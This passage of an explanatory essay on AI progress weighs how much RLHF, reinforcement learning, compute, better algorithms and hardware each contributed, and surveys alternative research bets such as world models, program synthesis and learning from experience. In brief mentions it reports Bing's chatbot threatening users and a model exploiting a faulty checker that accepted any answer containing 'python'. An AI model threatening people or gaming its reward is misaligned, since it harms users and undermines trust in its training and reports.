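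Later events suggest that $10 billion was too low an estimate of the reaction to ChatGPT. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months of launching. Two years later, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. If ChatGPT was responsible for an eighth of Microsoft's planned spending, that alone was $10 billion.

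But much of this spending would have come even without ChatGPT, only slightly later. OpenAI was testing a version of GPT-4 on exams in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT therefore probably brought the excitement forward by a few months at most. GPT-4 also used RLHF, but the exam scores that drew much of the attention were practically the same without it.

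Christiano's claim that others would have adopted RLHF also looks right. Anthropic published a chatbot trained on human preferences in April 2022, and DeepMind described another, Sparrow, that September. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had introduced the general method together in 2017, so these weren't independent discoveries, but they show that by late 2022 the technique no longer depended on one company. DPO appeared four months after Christiano's post and would have given latecomers an easier way to use the same human preference comparisons.

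His claim about imitation has held up less well. It is nearly true of knowledge, as LIMA and the GPT-4 exams suggest, but less true of how much people like a chatbot's answers. Raters had already preferred InstructGPT to its imitation-only version 73% of the time, and Tülu 3 and R1 both improved a lot when their developers added training on preferences. In the debate, people cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in February 2023, as an example of what a product without RLHF would be like. But nobody outside Microsoft knew exactly how it had been trained, and training on poor examples could have produced the same behaviour.

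The commenter was probably closer to right about the size of the reaction to ChatGPT, while Christiano was probably closer about how much of it depended on RLHF. RLHF itself seems more likely to have accelerated progress by a few weeks than by many months, but that estimate could be far too low if the race that followed ChatGPT permanently raised the rate of investment.

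## How far do the ingredients depend on one another and on computing power?

Every language model in the last two sections that learned by RL had already been pretrained, because RL can only reward answers that the model produces. Suppose that exactly one answer of 20 tokens earns a reward and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible answers. A computer trying a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^29. Usually more than one wording is acceptable, but even with a billion billion acceptable wordings, a random guess would have a chance of about one in 10^76 of earning the reward.

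If a base model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries writes eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, about eight of the 8,000 answers will be correct. GRPO then makes similar answers more likely, so the next successes come sooner. To write one particular 20-token answer that often, the model must give each right token a probability of about 71%, compared with 0.002% for a network that guesses at random. Starting from the base model therefore reduces the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) that the search has to settle from 312 to 10.

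Pretraining can begin from random weights because the text supplies the right token at every position, even when the network would have guessed wrong. AlphaGo Zero could begin from random play because its opponent was equally bad and every game had a winner. For language, a developer could try to get RL started with one-token answers, which random guessing gets right once in 50,000 attempts, or by giving partial credit.

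Partial credit can matter even after pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on random arithmetic problems whose answers often had many decimal places. All-or-nothing rewards came so rarely that training became unstable, so they rewarded answers for being close instead. Their formula gives an answer of 8,500 a reward of 0.495 when the right answer is 8,586. Strictly speaking, then, RL needs a starting point that sometimes earns a reward, and developers of language models get one through pretraining.

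### The same RL, different base models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two base models of 3 billion parameters identical RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

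Before any RL, Qwen did four things more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed them, fine-tuned Llama on those solutions, and repeated the RL. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35%, so length alone didn't explain the improvement.

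The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web text for these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite it, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After RL, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. The same amount of text in the same format, but without the habits, helped little.

RL would have looked weak if Gandhi and colleagues had tested only Llama, and strong if they had tested only Qwen. The 30-point difference between the models came from the combination of pretraining and RL, since both models had the same RL and both began with low scores. The evidence is for one puzzle and small models, though, and other tasks may need other habits. When Llama had learned all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but made the other two rarer, which might do more harm than good in a long proof.

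### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with each of five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
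| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the 29-point gain that correct rewards did. Someone who tested only this model, and only with correct rewards, would have attributed the whole gain to learning from checked answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

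Random rewards shouldn't favour any answer on average, but GRPO's limit on the size of each update introduces a bias. If the limit is 20% in each direction, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Beyond those limits, rewards that would push the probability further out have no effect, but rewards that would bring it back still do. For a token at 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so the only correction is upwards, and over many random rewards the model does more of what it already did most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, scores rose or fell by chance from one run to the next.

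One of this model's common habits, writing Python code, was useful. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, and training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Much of this benefit didn't require RL. Before RL training, making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

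### What later studies found

Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500 but attributed it mainly to memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any word for word. The standard chat format had also lowered the base model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain only restored the performance it had without that format.

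They then trained the model on their random arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen before. With correct rewards, it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. This is good evidence that improvement on new problems needs correct rewards. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the original result, because the arithmetic test also changed the kind of problem and the form of the reward.

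*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination affected its experiments, because none of its training datasets appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list may be incomplete, and Wu and colleagues were mainly concerned about the test problems. The paper emphasises entropy rather than contamination. Entropy is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and random rewards can change it without teaching the model anything about the right answers.

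The effect also depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. An instruction can apparently draw out a useful habit, which random updates may then reinforce. The limit on updates explains why the model changes at all, while the Python habit and memorisation explain what it changes towards, so the three explanations are compatible. How much each contributed is still unclear.

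The reward still matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a general-purpose Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Reversing 40% of rewards at random shrinks the average signal to a fifth of its normal size (1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2), but the signal still favors correct answers. At 50% the signal disappears, and the Qwen model learned nothing, while a Llama model collapsed at only 30%.

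An error that the model can exploit does much more damage. In another of the surveyed studies, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple tasks ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a sound checker. RL can clearly teach a model behavior that pretraining didn't, even if that behavior is useless. To measure how much a good reward contributed, an experiment needs a random-reward control and more than one family of base models.

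### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

Some of the four ingredients are worth using only with enough computing power, which the usual list leaves out. Epoch AI's 2026 reassessment of software progress suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of compute to pretraining from that of better methods. They took the scaling law from the opening section and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that grows with the year of publication, Y:

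N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀))

They treated the number of training tokens the same way. Here Y₀ is a reference year, and the constant a measures how fast better methods make each parameter more effective. They estimated a by fitting the law to about 230 models.

If their estimate is extended over 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, or a little over four orders of magnitude. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, or six orders of magnitude, so it accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. They also estimated how much each factor had lowered the models' loss, and attributed 60 to 95% of the reduction to compute. "Compute" here covers both larger models and more text, so it includes the amount of web data, but improvements in the quality of the text count as better methods.

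There are several statistical objections, some of which Ho and colleagues raise themselves:

- Models grew and methods improved over the same years, so the data can't easily separate the two.
- No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times, let alone 22,000. The larger figure comes from extending a trend.
- The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.
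- The fit can't tell better text from better use of the same text.

The split also gives odd results for particular models. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer, it attributes 79% of the improvement to more parameters and about 21% to better methods, even though the architecture had changed. Ho and colleagues separately estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They add that this may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

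Epoch AI's reassessment, which represents its author's views rather than the organisation's, is higher and less certain. Published estimates of software progress, including error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting post-training and better data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 41% of the combined growth at that best guess. Its share would be 70% at the low end of the interval and 29% at the high end, so the evidence doesn't establish whether compute or software contributes more.

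The author also has doubts about the best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would compound to nearly a million times, yet their designs aren't very different. Better data could explain part of the gain. Distillation is an extreme case: DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

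### When a method works better at scale

Another possible explanation is that some methods gain more from additional compute than others. A split between methods and compute then has no single right answer, however good the data are. Suppose a new architecture is worth a factor of 10 at today's scale and 100 after compute has grown 1,000-fold. Using both is equivalent to giving the old architecture 100,000 times its original compute. The credit depends on which change comes first:

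| Order | Credit to the architecture | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first, then compute | 10× (20%) | 10,000× (80%) |
| Compute first, then architecture | 100× (40%) | 1,000× (60%) |

The percentages are shares on a logarithmic scale. The rows differ by a factor of 10 that appears only when both changes are present. Averaging the shares over the possible orders of the two changes gives 30% and 70%. Ho and colleagues used this method, known as the Shapley value, for their second calculation. It divides the shared factor fairly, but it can't show what would have happened without the architecture or without the compute.

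This problem affects the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the total gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands at 2023 budgets. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), points out that this dependence on scale can make algorithms seem to improve when they haven't. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger, Ho and colleagues' method would still count its growing advantage as better algorithms every year.

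Engineering work can likewise be counted as either better software or more hardware. Byrnes gives the example of a company that keeps its chips 60% busy, buys more of them, and finds that the larger system runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but from outside it looks as if the company only bought more chips.

### GPT-2 for $73

A direct comparison of costs avoids fitting a curve to hundreds of models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight newer chips, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

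| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisations for the particular hardware and set-up | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar grows 30% a year. The others are guesses he chose to fit the total, and he stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't overlap, but Patel and Han found a large overlap between data and recipe gains when they measured both in compute.

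Only the factors for algorithms and data can be used to check the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who count operations rather than dollars. Together, these factors reduced the compute required 40-fold, halving it about every 16 months. That is slower than their central estimate of 8 months and slightly outside their range of 5 to 14 months. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and it leaves out the biggest architectural change because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also leaves out most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale.

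Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He expects optimisations to reach a limit, since a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time.

### What else contributes

Several other contributors are missing from both the list of four and most of these calculations. Byrnes's factor of 5 and the recipe gain of 3.7 that Patel and Han measured both combine the effect of optimisers with that of other changes. Byrnes considers the techniques that made long contexts practical very important, but found no measurement of their value. These accounts include no estimate for numerical stability, which keeps a long training run from breaking down. Its compute-equivalent gain would be hard to define, because a run that fails completely doesn't produce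 a slightly worse model that more compute could improve.

The effect of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, has been measured better. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on tests such as GPQA and MATH by as much as if they had been trained with roughly 10 times the compute. That estimate combines the effects of RL and longer answers.

Inference also competes with training for chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, reported an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, while OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. OpenAI instead released GPT-5, which according to Epoch AI used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and relied more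 on reasoning. Pretraining compute had therefore become a poor measure of the resources behind a model.

Researchers have measured the gain from tools only on particular tasks, such as Toolformer's gain of more than 20 times on several benchmarks. The gain has no limit on some questions, such as the exchange rate on a day after training ended, because a model can find the answer with a web search but could not learn it from any amount of pretraining.

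## Could another route reach the same capabilities?

Most measurements of how much an ingredient contributes come from a field that has spent most of its money on one recipe. Another idea may look worse only because it received a hundredth of the effort. So it matters why the field settled on this recipe and whether anyone is seriously trying another.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then at Google, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. According to Fortune (2026), she now runs Adaption Labs, a company that bets on adaptable systems over ever larger models. She therefore has a stake in the argument, though she wrote the essay before she ran the company.

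Her main example is deep learning itself. Between 1963 and 1988 researchers invented backpropagation three separate times. This method uses the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects a network's error. By 1989 they had also used it to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. But training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly because they have to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited logic programs, and the few neural-network chips didn't attract enough buyers to survive.

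In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). These chips were developed for video games, but they suited neural networks because they do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with four GPUs and the cores of two processors.

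Hooker thinks the lottery may be hiding good ideas today. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for vision, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. A new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so nobody builds one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, but that example is weaker because most diffusion language models use a Transformer and need the same multiplications.

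A design can lose this lottery even if it needs fewer operations to learn the same thing. Suppose design A keeps the chips 40% busy, while design B needs half as many operations but keeps them only 10% busy. B then takes twice as long to train, so a developer who pays for chips by the hour will choose A.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 to 29 times as many operations as the Transformer. Idle chips can't explain this gap because they don't add to the number of operations, so the Transformer didn't beat the LSTM only by using chips better. But how well each design used chips could have influenced which ones researchers spent years improving, and xLSTM did well once its developers had reworked recurrence to train in parallel.

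### Would somebody have found it anyway?

The parts of the Transformer were already known when the paper introducing it appeared in June 2017. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. In 2016, researchers at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017, Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation network that combined attention with convolutions and trained in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both the 2016 model and the Transformer, so those two projects weren't independent, but Facebook's team belonged to a rival company.

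Several groups were also making language models larger. In early 2017, Google described a recurrent language model with up to 137 billion parameters, most of them in a mixture of experts. That December, researchers at Baidu showed that the errors of language models fell along a smooth curve as training data grew. NVIDIA trained a Transformer with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in February 2020. Model size had doubled in six months. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI did. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two models. Both also followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, so the delay without OpenAI might have been longer.

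In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives another reason to expect rediscovery. He points out that the Kaplan error in balancing model size against data did little harm until training runs became very large, and that researchers corrected it fairly soon after that. He tentatively takes the history of language models as support for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency for whatever they are trying to do, except when the paradigm changes and they start trying to do something else. This history shows that people improve a recipe quickly once they have adopted it, but it is weaker evidence that they would have chosen this one.

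The two accounts are compatible. Hooker cites groups that trained networks on GPUs in 2004, 2006 and 2010, before AlexNet. GPUs probably determined when deep learning took off, and by then its success no longer depended on any one team. On this reading, unsuitable hardware delayed the field by decades, while losing a particular inventor would have delayed it by months or a few years.

Testing discarded ideas would provide better evidence. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but a funder could pick ten designs that researchers abandoned because they ran slowly, and pay for fast software and a few years of tuning for each. If several caught up with the Transformer, luck with hardware would explain much of its success; if none did, merit would be the better explanation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers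 can also influence chip design by writing algorithms for new hardware early, which creates a market for it. Dated drafts and code from teams that had no contact with each other would be useful evidence for assessing the claim of independent discovery.

### What the brain proves

The human brain is the only known system that has general intelligence without being built from these ingredients. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, has roughly 85 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. It shows that general intelligence requires neither trillions of words nor an exact stored copy of everything recently read, which full attention provides.

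For the other ingredients, the brain is less helpful:

- The brain is itself a network of neurons, so it can't show that networks are dispensable. It may show that backpropagation is. That method sends errors backwards through connections of matching strength, and neuroscientists haven't found neurons that do this, although some have proposed ways to approximate it.
- In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. TD-Gammon learned from much the same quantity, so the brain probably uses some form of reinforcement learning.
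- Children grow up with praise and correction, so the brain doesn't show that an assistant could do without human feedback.

The inference about data is the strongest, but evolution weakens it, because engineers may have to run their own search for the learning procedure that evolution gave humans. Having a body also complicates the inference. Qureshi and colleagues cite Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who argued that intelligence comes from having a body, and give the example of a child who learns to catch a ball by moving around. A child can choose what to look at and test a guess immediately, so an hour of experience could teach more than the same amount of recorded text. Extensive movement isn't essential, however. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who from birth could control little more than his head and eyes, won the Whitbread Book of the Year award.

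The larger problem is that nobody knows the brain's learning rules. The brain's existence proves that some learning procedure works, but people may not find it soon, and it may not run well on GPUs.

The brain may not save much arithmetic either. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, with uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Over 18 years that comes to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than twice the training compute of GPT-3. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 394,000 hours to do this, which would cost just under $800,000 at $2 an hour. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, people can't build a brain-like system because they don't know what to run on the chips, not because the chips cost too much.

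### Learning from experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argue that a system trained on human knowledge can't get far beyond it. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by running experiments.

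Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn continuously for months or years, from rewards that measure the consequences of their actions. For a cake recipe, the reward would be a good report from someone who ate the cake rather than an expert's approval of the recipe, because the expert might reject an unfamiliar recipe that makes a better cake. Their main example is AlphaProof, which generated about 100 million proofs of its own.

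They still leave a role for human data. Users would set goals and correct the reward, and an agent could use a language model's reasoning while it plans. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a more radical plan, which its investors Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver, but Ineffable appeared to have published no results by December 2026. Three of the people it hired in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program whose performance collapsed when DeepMind trained it without human games.

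Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. It aims to solve catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the company's goal, not yet achieved, as a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton's view of existing tools, or at least his emphasis, has also changed. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology was a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

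The main obstacle is getting started without pretraining, since RL needs some early successes to build on. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier RL systems never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn in a world built to teach it, but Sutton argues that the real world is far more complex than any simulator. Language is another obstacle. An agent could in principle rediscover arithmetic on its own, but it would have to learn to write English from people or their text, because no physical experiment would reveal that English speakers call a table a "table".

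The published result closest to Ineffable's aim comes from Tel Aviv University and Stanford. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes two models that start from scratch. One writes short programs that print sequences of symbols, and the other learns to predict the next symbol. The first earns a reward when its sequences help the second learn. With more compute, the second model got better at predicting real text, music, code and DNA that it had never seen in training. The models were small, and the method can't teach facts about the world, but it goes further than the experiment with cellular automata because the system also learned to generate its own training data.

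### World models instead of generated text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI. He argues that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more by watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). But people born blind become just as intelligent, which counts against the second claim if "watching" is meant literally.

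LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network doesn't predict every pixel. An encoder E converts the visible part of a video, x, and the hidden part, y, into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from one list to the other:

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

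In a film of a car passing a tree, the encoder can keep the car's speed and ignore the unpredictable movement of each leaf. But it could also learn to ignore everything. If it turns every video into a list of zeros, the loss is zero but the model is useless, so training needs another rule that makes the lists differ between videos.

The best-known results predate AMI. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm that used the model to plan picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings 65 to 80% of the time. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training target but found that current models were still brittle.

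AMI has raised $1.03 billion. Michael Rabbat, one of its founders, says it is still researching and building, with no published product plans or timetable, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

Other developers are building world models that still generate images or video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a Transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes, and the company claims that the model improves with more training compute. The Emirati university MBZUAI released PAN 2 in November. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model predicts changes in an internal representation, as LeCun recommends, but then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against what really happens. If such models plan as well as JEPA does, there is little reason to drop generation.

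A robot that stacks boxes perfectly wouldn't show that something other than a language model can write software, because those are different capabilities. V-JEPA 2 also used deep learning, attention and an enormous amount of internet video, so its success isn't evidence against needing those ingredients.

### Program synthesis with a network as guide

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who run the ARC Prize, founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue Chollet's idea of program synthesis guided by a neural network. The approach appeals because a short program can capture a rule exactly from two or three examples, whereas gradient descent usually needs many. The record ARC scores of 2024 to 2026 came from contest teams, Google and OpenAI rather than Ndea.

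In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger, who are outside the company, recently tested the symbolic half by building AlexNot, which has no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the data, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. For example, listing every cell of a 900-cell grid with ten colours takes about 2,990 bits. If a 60-bit program draws all but five cells correctly, and each correction takes 13 bits, the total is 125 bits. A program that stored the whole grid would be much longer, so the search selects the one that uses a rule.

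AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the neural winner of the 2025 contest. Wind's brute-force program had solved 1.6%. Combined with that neural winner, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, while the winner alone scored 24% in 2025. This supports Chollet's view that the two methods complement each other. However, Case and Danger could inspect the public puzzles while they built AlexNot, and they supplied its pattern-matchers by hand.

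The rapid improvement of general-purpose models is a challenge to Chollet's bet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same benchmark, and such models can already write and run their own programs.

### A brain-like algorithm instead of a large corpus

Byrnes expects a later kind of AI that wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to get from random weights to general intelligence. He thinks this is possible mainly because of the brain, and Carlsmith's estimate is consistent with the claim about compute. If training took so little compute, researchers could test ideas much faster than they can with language models, which is one reason Byrnes expects sudden progress once somebody finds the right approach.

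Byrnes's forecast has no company or working system behind it. An obvious objection is that thousands of laboratories could already afford the small amount of compute he thinks general intelligence needs, yet none has found the algorithm. Hooker's history partly answers this objection, because backpropagation also looked unpromising for decades. But backpropagation was held back by a lack of suitable chips, whereas Byrnes says the main obstacle to his algorithm is that nobody has discovered it yet.

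### Tests that would count

To show that an ingredient is unnecessary, developers have to build a system without it that matches a benchmark score chosen in advance. They also have to count all the compute used, including the compute behind any model the system learned from. The scores below come from systems that used the usual ingredients.

| Bet | Ingredient it drops | Result that would show it to be unnecessary |
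|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Human data | A system proves as many problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad as AlphaProof did, at similar compute, with no human proofs or text in its training |
| LeCun | Generative language modelling | A system matches DeepSeek V3's 59.1% on GPQA Diamond at similar compute without training to predict tokens, apart from a small decoder that puts its answers into words |
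| Chollet | Deep learning as the sole method | A guided program search matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with far less training compute |
| Byrnes | Large training corpora | A model matches V3's 88.5% on MMLU at similar compute after reading no more than 200 million tokens |

The first test covers only mathematics, where a system can work in a formal language without English. The third test still uses a neural network, so only a program like AlexNot could show that the puzzles don't require deep learning.

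A system that matched AlphaProof with no human data but needed 50 times the compute would also be informative. By the delay formula, doing without that data would mean a delay of about 2.4 years, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.
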